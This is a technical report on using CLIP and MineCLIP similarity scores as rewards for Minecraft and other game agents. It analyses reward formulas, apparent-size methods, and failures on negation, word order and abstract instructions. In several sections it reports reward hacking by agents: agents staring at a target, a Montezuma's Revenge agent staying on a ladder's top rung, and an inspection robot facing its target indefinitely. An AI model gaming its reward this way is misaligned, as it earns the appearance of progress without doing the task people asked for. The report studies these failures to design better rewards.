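The reward described earlier, $\max(P - 1/N,\ 0)$, called DIRECT, explains this behaviour. Suppose $N$, the number of sentences, is ten and $P$, the probability of the true one, is 0.9 while the portal is in view. Each step then gives the agent 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 100 steps of staring give it 80. Walking closer could add at most 0.1 per step, because $P$ cannot exceed 1. Going through the portal would complete the task, but the agent might then lose sight of the portal and stop receiving most of the reward.

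Their remedy, DELTA, is the step-by-step change in probability, $P_t - P_{t-1}$. These changes add up to the final probability minus the first one. If $P$ is 0.9 when the agent starts to stare and still 0.9 after 100 steps, the total is 0. If $P$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the agent finds the portal, the total is 0.8, however long the agent keeps looking. Glancing away and back adds nothing, because the fall in $P$ cancels the rise.

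DELTA doesn't reward the agent for standing still, but it gives little reward for approaching either. If $P$ is already 0.9 from a distance, walking all the way to the portal earns at most 0.1. Fan and colleagues report that DELTA worked better for static objects, but their only figures for the comparison come from four tasks with animals, where DELTA did much worse. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded according to the game state, averaged over three training runs.

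| Task | DIRECT | Plain probability | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A likely reason is that animals move. A cow soon wanders out of view, so an agent can keep earning the DIRECT reward only by following it. These tasks also gave the agent a separate reward for success, and an agent that stays near a cow has many chances to take the right action by accident. Under DELTA, the agent loses reward whenever the cow walks out of view.

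The plain probability did about as badly as DELTA, although it differs from DIRECT only in lacking the subtraction and the floor at zero. Because of the floor, DIRECT gives the agent no reward for frames in which MineCLIP's probability is no higher than chance. So MineCLIP's output can make a useful reward or a nearly useless one, depending on how the researcher converts it.

DELTA is also sensitive to noise. If an agent's approach raises $P$ from 0.5 to 0.8 over 50 steps, the gain is 0.006 per step, which is hard to detect if $P$ also jumps up or down by 0.05 between steps. Chen and colleagues found this weakness in their own reward, which did not use CLIP. When they subtracted one image's score from another's, agents learned less well than with a network trained to compare the two images directly. They explain that subtracting unreliable scores gives an even less reliable result.

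Agents also learn to stare at a target when their reward doesn't come from a CLIP model. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes an inspection robot that was rewarded at every step for facing its target, so it stood still and faced it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to use a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In both cases, the agent could collect a reward repeatedly for what was only a step towards the goal. DELTA prevents that repetition, but the MineCLIP probability it is calculated from still depends mainly on what is in view.

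### CLIP4MC: using apparent size as a measure of progress

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the score reflect progress. Their model, CLIP4MC, has the same architecture as MineCLIP, but its training takes into account how large the thing named in the text appears on screen. They reasoned that an agent usually has to approach its target before acting on it, and that a closer target looks larger.

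To estimate the size, they changed MineCLIP's image encoder to produce an embedding for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 160 patches for a frame of 160 × 256 pixels. If the passage mentions a cow, the program compares every patch with every name on MineDojo's keyword list and keeps only the patches where "cow" is the best match and the similarity is at least 0.295. It then draws a box around the largest connected group of these patches and uses the box's area as the cow's size. This requires no extra training, but a cow that MineCLIP fails to recognise counts as absent.

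Their first idea was to give a matching clip and passage less weight in training when the target was small. This didn't work, because the model still learned to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. So they changed the labels instead. When the target is small, the program sometimes swaps the clip with a random one from the batch, and the model then learns to treat the original clip as a mismatch. The probability of a swap is

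$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{A}{0.02}\right)$$

where $A$ is the share of the picture that the box covers. If the program finds no cow, the probability is 50%. If the cow covers 1% of the picture it is 25%, and at 2% or more the program never swaps. Over many examples, the model learns to give a distant cow a lower similarity than a nearer one. The ceiling of 50% is there to preserve what MineCLIP already knows about activities that have no visible target.

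Two percent of the picture is a box about 29 pixels square. Once a cow is larger than that, the swaps no longer train the model to score a closer cow higher. They can help the model distinguish a distant cow from a fairly near one, but not a cow within reach from one the agent is hitting.

CLIP4MC's score follows size more closely than MineCLIP's. Over 5,000 steps of "hunt a cow", the correlation between the reward and the logarithm of the cow's size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP. Jiang and colleagues then trained agents on eight tasks with each model's reward, plus a large reward from the game for success. They also retrained MineCLIP on their own cleaned selection of videos, to separate the effect of better data from that of the swaps. The success rates below are percentages, measured from the game state and averaged over four runs.

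| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, retrained | MineCLIP, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.5 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Shear wool | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Combat a spider | 85.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Combat a zombie | 70.4 | 63.6 | 57.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 | 17.3 | 11.6 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Hunt a pig | 30.6 | 14.1 | 1.5 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP4MC helped most with hunting, where the animal flees after the first hit and the agent has to chase it. It made almost no difference to milking and shearing, which take a single action once the agent is close enough. Spiders and zombies come to the agent, so it doesn't have to chase them. This pattern fits the idea that the official score gives too little guidance on approaching a target, although better training data account for part of the improvement.

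Results vary widely between runs. For hunting a cow, the official MineCLIP averages 11.6%, with a standard error of 11.1. If one of four runs learns the task and the other three fail, the standard error will be about as large as the average, as it is here. The gap for the sheep, 45.9% against 28.5%, could be due to chance.

MineCLIP's reward can also work much better than it did here. Fan and colleagues reached 83.5% on "hunt a cow" with DIRECT, the same formula that Jiang and colleagues used. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also used self-imitation learning, in which the agent stores its best attempts and practises copying them. A reward that guides the agent poorly may still be enough to produce a few lucky successes for it to imitate.

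### Rewarding the target's area directly

Jiang and Lu compare the video with only the target that the agent has to aim at, instead of the whole instruction. The language model GPT-4 first identifies the target, which is "sheep" for the instruction "harvest wool". A modified MineCLIP then marks the patches where the target appears. Their "focal reward" increases with the number of marked patches and gives more weight to those near the centre of the screen, because a player has to aim at a target to interact with it.

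The focal reward rose from 0.029 to 0.046 to 0.071 as the agent approached the cow. Its correlation with distance was between −0.70 and −0.84. Agents trained with the focal reward succeeded in 71.3% of attempts at hunting a cow, compared with 3.8% for agents trained with the MineCLIP reward. The rates were 68.8% and 5.3% for a sheep, 58.3% and 2.3% for a pig, and 29.5% and 0% for a chicken.

In a test with at least two cows nearby, the extra weight at the centre raised the success rate from 14.5% to 67.0%. Jiang and Lu explain that an unweighted reward can lead the agent to keep both cows in view instead of approaching either one. This is another form of staring, which they had designed the reward to prevent.

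The focal reward doesn't depend on the verb, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same reward for the same view. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that this gives up some of MineCLIP's generality. The agent learns what to do with the cow only from the 100 points that the game gives for success. Its high success rates therefore depend on a check of the game state, which isn't available for "build a beautiful house".

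### Where apparent size stops being useful

Size is a reasonable measure of progress when the task is mostly to reach something that already exists, but in a building task the target doesn't exist at the start. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the size of a hole before the agent has dug it, and they expected their label swaps not to help with creative tasks.

In Jiang and Lu's digging experiment, an agent trained with the MineCLIP reward for "dig a hole" tended to dig out one block, stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. An agent trained with the focal reward for "hole" stood inside the hole and kept digging downwards, perhaps because the hole then filled more of its view. Jiang and Lu consider both behaviours reasonable interpretations of the instruction, but for someone who wanted a deep hole, the MineCLIP reward encouraged the wrong one.

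They say their method does not suit building a house. Camera geometry is one reason. When an agent halves its distance to a wall, the wall's area on the screen roughly quadruples, as long as the wall still fits. Adding a second storey of the same size only doubles the area. So an agent can raise its score more by stepping closer to a wall than by building more of the house.

To trade with a villager (one of the game's computer-controlled characters), the agent first has to approach it, and the villager's size in the image tracks that approach. But the trade itself takes place in a menu, and afterwards the villager looks the same as before.

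If the instruction is to leave something alone, a size-based reward points the wrong way. Suppose a player asks an agent to stay away from the neighbours' sheep. The sheep look largest when the agent is disobeying. Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent has to approach even a target it should keep away from, because it learns by trial and error. That may justify the reward early in training, but it doesn't make closeness a sign of success. (Whether the text encoder registers the word "not" at all is a separate problem.)

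### Facts that no frame shows

A better measure of approach would still miss facts that decide whether the agent succeeded. For "milk a cow", Jiang and Lu distinguish the target object, the cow, from the target item, a bucket of milk. The agent has to look at the cow, but the game checks for the milk. The cow looks the same after milking, and at most the bucket in the agent's hand looks different. If the agent puts the bucket away, the next frames may not show that it succeeded.

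Besides the screen image, Fan and colleagues' MineDojo gives the agent the contents of its 36 inventory slots, its health and position, the blocks immediately around it and the source of any damage. MineCLIP receives only the images. Minecraft's normal display shows nine of the inventory slots, and a player has to open a menu to see the rest. An image model therefore can't reliably check an instruction such as "collect 20 blocks of dirt", even if it recognises dirt perfectly.

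The camera also faces only one way, and Cai and colleagues note that a single observation covers only a small fraction of the terrain. If an agent builds a pen for its sheep and then turns around, the sheep can escape behind the agent without changing the image that CLIP scores.

An image also doesn't show who placed a block. Minecraft generates villages with houses in them, and an agent told to build a house could walk up to one. If its view of that house were identical to a view of a house it had built, any model that scored only the image would have to give both the same score. A human judge with a single screenshot couldn't tell them apart either. A judge who watched the whole attempt could see whether the agent placed the blocks, but MineCLIP scores 16 frames at a time, and the agent may have built the house minutes earlier.

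Even the game state may not be enough if an evaluator checks it only at the end. Minecraft doesn't normally record who placed a block, so the evaluator has to compare the world before and after the attempt or log the agent's actions. Similarly, a pickaxe the agent crafted looks the same as one it took from a chest, both on screen and in the inventory list. But the game also counts how many items of each kind a player has crafted, so an evaluator can check whether that count has gone up.

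## Why does the score miss negation, order and unfinished work?

An agent can fail an instruction by doing the steps in the wrong order, stopping halfway, or doing something the player asked it not to do. The right objects are on the screen in all of these cases, so a score that depends mostly on the objects in view does little to distinguish these failures from success.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested for these errors in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Crafter and Minigrid. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In the Minigrid task, which is set in a grid world, the agent moves through a series of rooms and has to touch several objects in a given order.

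Huang and colleagues tried two reward models, both based on cosine similarity. Pixl2R compares the instruction with only the latest frame, and ELLM- compares it with a short stretch of the trajectory. Because the games look cartoonish or abstract, the researchers first trained CLIP further on clips paired with the right instructions, using about 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. They also tried X-CLIP, a similar model trained on videos instead of still images.

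They then took matching pairs and altered either the clip or the instruction. The table applies their alterations to two instructions from *Montezuma's Revenge*, "climb down the middle ladder" and "jump right to the yellow rope".

| Alteration | Clip | Instruction | Has the agent complied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the clip | Ladder, played backwards | Climb down the ladder | No |
| Negate the instruction | Ladder | Do not climb down the ladder | No |
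| Rephrase the instruction | Ladder | Go down the ladder in the middle | Yes |
| Swap the order | Rope, then ladder | Ladder, then rope | No |
| Cut the clip | Ladder only | Ladder, then rope | No |
| Cut the instruction | Ladder, then rope | Ladder only | Arguably yes |

A good reward model would keep its score high for the rephrased instruction and lower it sharply for the negated one, even though the rephrasing changes more words.

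The trained models distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones, but in all three games they also gave high scores to the altered pairs. The problem was especially clear for negated instructions. Some of these errors were unavoidable because Pixl2R scores a single frame, which doesn't show the order of earlier events. A high score for a shortened instruction also isn't clearly a mistake, since an agent that climbs down the ladder and then jumps to the rope has carried out the instruction "climb down the ladder". Neither point justifies high scores for negated instructions such as "do not climb down the ladder".

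An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. On test pairs from Crafter, the CLIP version of ELLM- had 98% precision and 97% recall, though its precision was only 88% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 73% in Minigrid. Huang and colleagues found that agents could still learn badly from a model with 98% precision, because they encountered situations in training that were unlike the test pairs. X-CLIP, which learns from videos, had even lower precision, at 21% in Crafter and 17% in Minigrid, so most of the pairs it accepted were false positives.

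### State entanglement and composition insensitivity

Huang and colleagues divide the errors into two faults. In the first, which they call "state entanglement", the score reflects shared words but does not measure how the agent's actions change the state of the game. Their example is "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The sentences share an action and an object, so their embeddings may be close, but the two pills have very different effects.

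The example with changed colours is only an illustration, since the tests for this fault used reversed clips and negated instructions. A door may be a better example. A clip of an agent opening a door contains the same frames as a clip of the door closing, in reverse order, and the sentences "open the door" and "close the door" differ by one word. A model that matches doors to the word "door" can score all four combinations of clip and sentence about equally.

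The second fault, "composition insensitivity", affects instructions with several parts. If the instruction is "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", the model may reward an agent that only picks up the tool. If it is "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", the model may give a high score to an agent that does the maintenance while the machinery is still running.

Even a short instruction can have several parts. "Cut down the tree", an example from Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), requires both an action and an object. Their paper, *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, treats an instruction as a set of constraints on the agent's actions, the states it passes through and the order of events. An attempt complies only if it meets all of them. A similarity score doesn't apply this rule, so an attempt that meets only some of the constraints typically gets a somewhat lower score rather than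 zero.

It is hard to choose a threshold because a score can fall just below it either when the agent leaves out a step or when the model scores a perfect attempt slightly too low. Huang and colleagues (2023) conclude that no single threshold can separate these two cases in practice.

Reward models that follow a list of instructions also need a rule for when one is finished and the next begins. Pixl2R and ELLM- add up the rewards for the current instruction and move on when the total reaches 2.0. If an agent stands beside the ladder without climbing it and gets a similarity of 0.2 at every step, the total reaches 2.0 after ten steps and the model moves on to the rope. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the total doesn't guarantee that the agent has carried out the instruction.

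### What happens when an embedding adds up its parts

Both faults would occur if an embedding were roughly the sum of a separate contribution from each word. Researchers call a model like this a "bag of words", because it captures which words are present but not how they are arranged.

Suppose the text encoder adds up the steps of an instruction, where "turn off the machinery" contributes (1, 0, 0) and "perform maintenance" contributes (0, 1, 0). An instruction to do both then has the embedding (1, 1, 0) in either order. If the video encoder also adds up what it detects, a video of both steps has the embedding (1, 1, 0) whichever comes first. The cosine similarity between the instruction and the video is therefore 1 even if the agent does the maintenance before turning off the machinery, which is dangerous.

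A video of only the first step has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with the full instruction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In general, if an instruction has $n$ equally weighted steps, all at right angles to one another, and the agent completes $k$ of them, the cosine is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

So an agent that does a quarter of the work gets half the full score, and one that stops after nine of ten steps gets 95% of it. CLIP's scores for good matches are often around 0.3, so missing the last step would lower the score by only about 0.015. A change of camera angle could easily have a larger effect.

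The score handles negation worse, because it can rank a video that violates the instruction above one that follows it. Suppose "break the block" has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and the word "not" adds (0, 0, 1), so that "do not break the block" becomes (3, 4, 1). A video of an agent breaking the block, at (3, 4, 0), has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the negated instruction, while a video of an agent swimming, at (4, −3, 0), has a similarity of 0.

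| Video | "Break the block" | "Do not break the block" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks the block | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Agent swims | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The swimmer scores 0 on the second instruction despite obeying it, while the agent that disobeys it scores 0.98. The word "not" changes the embedding only in a direction unrelated to either video.

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer rather than a sum, so it could learn to use word order. The example describes how the encoder behaves if learning more than a sum does little to reduce its training loss.

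### Why training seldom penalises the error

Researchers first measured this behaviour on photographs and captions. *Winoground* (Thrush et al., 2022) tests whether a model can match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same embedding and could only guess. None of the tested models, including CLIP, did much better than chance.

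*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do About It?* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) showed that a model can do well on standard image-search tests without using word order, because the words alone are usually enough to identify the right caption. The same is true of CLIP's training task, where word order matters only if the batch also contains another caption with nearly the same words.

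Such rivals are rare. Suppose CLIP's 400 million captions include exactly one that has the same words as "a dog chasing a cat" in another order. Each batch holds 32,767 other captions, so if the batches are random, the chance of both captions appearing together is about 1 in 12,000. When they do, an encoder that can't distinguish them has a loss of at least 0.69 on that caption, as with the two passages about cows. Averaged over all batches, learning the word order would reduce the loss by about 0.00006, far less than recognising the dog and the cat does.

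A reward model that learns from clips of a game has the same weakness. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *FoMo rewards* that a bag-of-words model can recognise a person and a hat without recognising that the person is wearing the hat. They expect the embeddings of "do A then B" and "do B then A" to be extremely close.

Negation is also hard to learn because people seldom mention what a picture doesn't contain. *Know "No" Better* (2025) partly attributes CLIP's trouble with "no", "not" and "without" to a shortage of suitable captions. Narrated game videos could even teach the wrong association. If a player says "don't dig straight down" while standing over a deep hole, MineCLIP's training moves the embedding of that sentence closer to footage of holes.

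Huang and colleagues (2023) also attribute these errors to the way neural networks learn. Training favours models whose output changes gradually as the input changes, so a clip that nearly matches an instruction tends to get nearly the full score. This can help a learning agent, which needs some reward before it first succeeds, but it also gives a high score to an attempt that is wrong in one decisive detail.

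### Training against reversed and incomplete attempts

Researchers can add hard negatives to a training batch that lacks them. A hard negative is a wrong example that closely resembles the right one, such as the correct caption with its words rearranged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP with hard negatives and greatly improved its results on their word-order tests.

The method was less successful with game agents. Huang and colleagues included hard negatives when they trained their reward models, altering pairs in much the same way as in their tests, but the models still produced false positives. The hard negatives may have helped somewhat, but they don't report how many they used or compare the models with versions trained without them.

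Lubana and colleagues got better results from a different kind of reward model. They connected an image model to a language model and used as the reward the log-probability that the language model assigns to the instruction after processing the frames. They tested it on seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, with about 4,300 attempts per task. In one version, they trained the connection between the two models only on correct clips. In another, they also trained it so that the instruction got a low probability when the clip ran backwards or repeated a single frame. The table gives the average log-probability for four of the tasks. Values closer to zero mean a better match.

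| Task | Correct clips only: forwards | Correct clips only: backwards | With wrong clips: forwards | With wrong clips: backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put all matching objects in a container | −0.80 | −1.18 | −1.52 | −77.28 |
| Put one object in a container | −4.56 | −5.72 | −6.55 | −32.30 |
| Put an object in one container, then another, then back | −6.22 | −6.33 | −9.71 | −9.83 |
| Rotate an object by a given angle | −4.10 | −4.08 | −4.65 | −4.61 |

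After training on correct clips only, the model barely distinguished the two directions. For the first task, the difference was 0.38, which makes the instruction only about 1.5 times as probable for the forward clip as for the reversed one. Training with wrong clips increased the difference to more than 75. On five of the seven tasks, the difference was at least 14.

The two failures suggest that the model may have learned to detect where objects end up, but not the order of events in general. When a clip of an object going into a container runs backwards, it ends with the object outside, so the last frame is enough to reject it. In the third task, the object ends where it started, and only the middle of the clip shows which container came first. The model hardly distinguished the two directions in that task, and for rotation it gave the backward clip a slightly higher value.

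The model was much better at noticing a wrong colour. With training on correct clips only, changing the colours in the instruction for the single-object task lowered the log-probability from −4.50 to −8.91. This is the difference between the red pill and the blue pill, and the model detected it without any hard negatives. A likely reason is that the training instructions named many different colours, so the model had to use colour to predict them. No training clip ran backwards, so the model had no similar reason to learn direction. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the altered instructions could differ in length by a few tokens.)

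### Teaching CLIP the word "not"

Several recent papers try to fix negation in CLIP itself. *Know "No" Better* uses language models, one of which also receives the images, to write the missing captions, which contain negation and correctly describe a picture. Training on these captions produces a model called NegationCLIP. Image generators followed negated prompts better when they used its text encoder instead of CLIP's.

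*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) changes the training task as well. It adjusts the first layers of CLIP's text encoder with two objectives, one for negation of things present in the image and one for negation of things absent from it. An evaluator needs the first kind to recognize when an agent breaks a rule. If the instruction is "do not hit the sheep" and the agent is hitting one, the instruction negates something visible on the screen.

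Other researchers argue that CLIP already encodes negation to some extent and that the similarity score makes poor use of it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots the text embeddings of sentences such as "there is a woman" and their negations. Sentences about different things form well-separated clusters, while a sentence and its negation stay close together. The same happened in the block-breaking example, where "not" moved the embedding only slightly. The plot uses t-SNE, which distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, so it can't show exactly how close a sentence is to its negation.

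The paper proposes a two-stage repair, modelled on a theory of how people process negation. The first stage identifies what the sentence negates, and the second inverts its meaning. In the block-breaking example, the method would find the part (3, 4, 0) and reverse it to (−3, −4, 0). The cosine would then be −1 for the agent that breaks the block and 0 for the swimmer, so the swimmer would correctly score higher.

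*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It reports evidence that a direction in CLIP's embedding space already corresponds to negation, and it shifts embeddings along that direction at inference time. If this works reliably, CLIP already encodes negation, and training on more captions is not the only remedy. The paper also confirms that, as of 2026, ordinary CLIP models still retrieve images that contradict the negation in a query.

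These repairs deal with the meaning of a sentence about an image, but an instruction not to do something usually applies to a whole attempt. Suppose a player tells an agent to leave the neighbours' sheep alone, and the agent hits a sheep in 20 of the 6,000 frames of a five-minute attempt. Suppose a repaired model scores every frame correctly, giving 1 if the agent is complying and 0 if it isn't. The maximum over the attempt is 1 and the mean is 0.997, so the agent passes by either measure. The minimum is 0, which correctly fails the agent, but an evaluator can't use the minimum for every instruction, because almost any successful attempt to find an ocean begins with frames that have no ocean in them.

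## What makes an abstract instruction harder to score than a concrete one?

An evaluator can check whether an agent has followed "find the ocean" by looking for water. For "make the village safe", the evaluator first has to decide what counts as safe, and may then find that no screenshot shows it. Most instructions fall between these two. The table orders them by how well the game's appearance shows whether the agent succeeded.

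| The instruction asks for | Example | What a similarity score can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible thing | Find the ocean | Water on the screen | How close the agent came |
| A change | Milk a cow | The cow, perhaps a bucket | Whether the milking happened |
| A category with many forms | Build a house | Typical parts, such as a door and a roof | Whether an unusual building counts |
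| A quality | Build a beautiful house | A house like those that captions call beautiful | Whether people would like this one |
| A purpose | Make the village safe | Walls and torches | Whether the villagers survive |

How hard an instruction is to score is unrelated to how hard it is to carry out. Obtaining a diamond takes a player a long time, but a glance at the inventory shows whether they have one. Making a room cosy may take only a single carpet, yet two people could still disagree about whether the room is cosy.

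Many instructions belong in several rows at once. "Build a haunted house with zombie inside", one of the creative tasks in *MINEDOJO*, includes a visible thing, a category and a quality. *STEVE-Audio* (Lenzen, Raut and Melnik, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to get a bed and put it on the roof next to a dog, without stealing the bed from a village. A picture can show the bed, the roof and the dog but not where the bed came from, so an attempt that looks perfect can still be a failure.

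### When the picture doesn't contain the answer

A few screenshots usually give people enough information to tell whether a building is a house and whether they find it beautiful. A better image model might therefore correct any mistakes a similarity score makes in these cases.

Any image model may be unable to tell whether an agent achieved an instruction's purpose, because the evidence may be outside the image. Suppose 100 attempts at "make the village safe" all end with the same view of a wall and some torches, but zombies then enter 30 of the villages through a gap behind the camera. A judge who sees only that view has to give all 100 attempts the same verdict, so at most 70 of the verdicts can be correct.

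The remedy is to test what the agent built. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) does this for devices that agents build in Minecraft. The agent submits a finished world, $s^*$. The evaluator then applies a stimulus $u$, such as pressing a button, and lets the game run:

$$s_0^{\text{test}} = u(s^*), \qquad s_{t+1}^{\text{test}} \sim \tau(\cdot \mid s_t^{\text{test}})$$

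Here $\tau$ stands for the game's rules, which produce each state from the one before. A program records the state at every tick and checks whether the device did what the instruction required, regardless of how the device looks.

For the village, the stimulus could be nightfall with zombies nearby, and the program could count the villagers at dawn. Somebody would first have to decide whether "safe" means one night or ten, and whether losing one villager is acceptable. The program could then use the count to score the agent.

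### An instruction is not a caption

CLIP scores an instruction as if it were a caption, but an instruction describes what someone should do. An image of the finished result may match the instruction poorly even when the agent has carried it out correctly.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialGrammar*, ran into this problem with software that furnishes virtual rooms. In one test, a user edits a room through a series of requests, and CLIP scores a picture of the room after each one. If the user asks for a TV stand and then says "Add a sofa", the picture should contain both. Tang and colleagues considered the second request unsuitable for scoring the finished room, so they compared the picture with "A living room with a TV stand and a sofa" instead.

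Whoever writes the new sentence has to know everything the user asked for earlier and hasn't since withdrawn, and the instruction doesn't contain that information. The new sentence also no longer mentions adding anything, so a room that had a sofa from the start fits it just as well.

The difference is clearer when the user asks for something to be removed. If the instruction is "remove the armchair", a picture that still contains the armchair would score higher when compared with the instruction itself. A description of the finished room is a better comparison because it doesn't mention an armchair. But captions rarely list everything in a picture, so a leftover armchair may lower the score only slightly.

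Instructions further down the table are harder to rewrite as captions. "Build a beautiful house" easily becomes "a beautiful house", but for "make the village safe" the writer has to choose a particular solution, perhaps "a village with a stone wall and torches". An agent that protects the villagers in some other way would then get a low score. The caption writer has made the difficult judgement about what safety looks like, and CLIP only measures how well the picture matches it.

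A picture can also match the words without being a possible result of the action. In *MineDreamer*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to draw what an agent should see next. When they trained it only on pictures of finished actions, it tended to add the result to whatever was on the screen. If the agent was facing the sky and the instruction was "Break dirt", the model could draw a broken block of dirt in the sky. They called this "Goal Illusion" and reduced it by adding pictures from earlier in the action to the training data.

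### What researchers have measured in game agents

A direct test would compare CLIP scores with human judgments of agents' attempts at instructions that ask for a quality or a purpose. Published results of this kind are hard to find. MineCLIP's F1 score of 63.7 for "build a house" is among the closest, but that figure comes from YouTube footage rather than agents' attempts.

Zhou and colleagues designed the *MineDreamer* agent to follow abstract instructions, but they use "abstract" differently from this report. They call "chop a tree" abstract because it doesn't tell the agent which keys to press. Their agent draws a picture of the next step, converts it into a MineCLIP embedding and acts on that.

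The researchers gave their agent five simple instructions, with ten attempts of two and a half minutes each, and measured the results from the game state rather than by similarity. The agent collected 2.1 times as much dirt and 1.4 times as much wood as STEVE-1. The researchers also ran 50 attempts at each of three two-part tasks, which they scored by definite rules instead of similarity. A tower, for example, had to be at least seven blocks high. On the hardest task, digging down and then mining sideways for diamonds, their agent succeeded in 10% of attempts and STEVE-1 in none.

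In one of their comparisons, pictures that fitted the instruction better made little difference to what the agent achieved. They asked 25 people to compare the agent's imagined pictures with those of InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model that they had trained on the same data. People chose the agent's own pictures as better at following the instruction about 69% of the time. Yet the agent did nearly as well when it used InstructPix2Pix's pictures as its goals. It collected an average of 22.9 logs instead of 24.3, and 59.5 blocks of dirt instead of 65.2, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

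Lenzen and colleagues also counted items when they extended STEVE-1 to take sounds as goals. The agent collected 8 times as much dirt and 1.8 times as much wood with a sound as with a written instruction. They suspect this is because sound matches the video more closely than narration does. But the agent did much worse with sounds on placing tasks. Placing dirt sounds very similar to digging it, so the sound identified the material but not whether to dig or place it.

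The evidence is missing partly because earlier agents couldn't attempt the harder instructions. Lifshitz and colleagues limited their MineCLIP evaluation to single-step tasks, and they report that STEVE-1 couldn't build a house. Without successful houses, nobody can test whether a score separates them from failures. The researchers hoped that others would extend their method to longer tasks.

The closest evidence therefore comes from outside agent evaluation. It can show which distinctions tend to be difficult, but nearly all of it concerns the original CLIP or similar models, which score single images, so it can't give MineCLIP's error rate on an agent's attempts.

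### One description, twelve tangrams

A house can be a wooden cottage, a stone tower or a cave with a door, and people recognise all three as houses. Tangrams, black figures made from the same seven flat pieces, are an extreme case of this ability. People readily describe one as a dancer or a man with a flag, although no single piece looks like either.

Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, used recordings of a game in which one player describes a tangram and the other picks it out of twelve. He gave CLIP the first description from each of 991 opening rounds and ranked the twelve figures by cosine similarity, which resembles choosing the best of twelve attempts at one instruction. CLIP's smallest standard version ranked the right figure first in 17.76% of rounds, compared with 8.33% for guessing and about 77% for people choosing after the first message. It ranked the right figure in the top five in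 55.3% of rounds, compared with 41.7% for guessing.

The result held when Bingham repeated the test with sets of twelve drawn from 1,013 other tangrams, and CLIP was right 20.58% of the time. It did somewhat worse on shapes that people name in many different ways, though the variety of names explains only a small part of the variation in its accuracy. CLIP may therefore also be poor at scoring instructions whose meaning people dispute.

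Accuracy depends heavily on the model. A larger CLIP reached 26.24% on the original twelve figures, and SigLIP-large, a related model with a different training loss, reached 39.46%. Versions of CLIP trained on another collection of web images scored only about 15%. Bingham concludes that the weakness isn't inherent to this way of training. Even the best of these models was right only about half as often as people.

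The wording of a description also affects how well CLIP matches it to an image. Bingham added phrases such as "a black tangram silhouette of" to the descriptions to help CLIP, but the smallest version's accuracy fell from 17.76% to 12.41%. He suggests that the shared words made the descriptions more alike, so the figures were harder to tell apart.

Tangrams have no colour or texture, and CLIP seldom saw them in training. A Minecraft house has windows, planks and a door, so CLIP should recognise an ordinary one far more often than a tangram. The tangram result is more relevant to a house that lacks these parts or is made entirely of dirt.

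### Real game maps and random ones

A score should distinguish a house from a collection of house parts. In *The Five-Dollar Model*, Merino, Negri and colleagues (2023) were building a small generator of game graphics and wanted to use CLIP to grade its output. They first ran a test of this kind, checking whether CLIP could tell real graphics from random ones.

The researchers had three sets of captioned images. The maps looked like parts of an old role-playing game and consisted of 10 × 10 tiles, each showing something like a tree or a door. The sprites were tiny pictures of characters, and the third set was emojis. For each set, the researchers paired the real captions with images made of randomly chosen tiles or pixels. The table gives the average scores, which are cosines multiplied by 2.5.

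| Images | Real | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.010 |
| Sprites | 0.803 | 0.638 | 0.165 |
| Emojis | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.095 |

CLIP clearly separated the real sprites and emojis from noise. For the maps, the difference in cosine similarity was only 0.004. One of the map generators later averaged 0.765 on new captions, so by this measure its maps were slightly better than the ones people had made.

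Merino and colleagues suggest that random maps score well because each tile already depicts something. Arithmetic supports their explanation: with 16 kinds of tile, the chance that a random map of 100 tiles lacks a particular kind is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. If a caption mentions trees, a random map almost certainly contains one, but it lacks the arrangement, such as a path that leads to a house. A random sprite, by contrast, is only a patch of coloured pixels, with no recognisable part of a character.

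Minecraft blocks are also recognizable on their own, so an agent that scatters doors, fences and planks over a field puts many of the parts of a house on the screen. Evaluators could copy the researchers' check by randomly rearranging the blocks of a finished house and scoring it again. If the score hardly falls, the score is weak evidence of whether the agent built a house.

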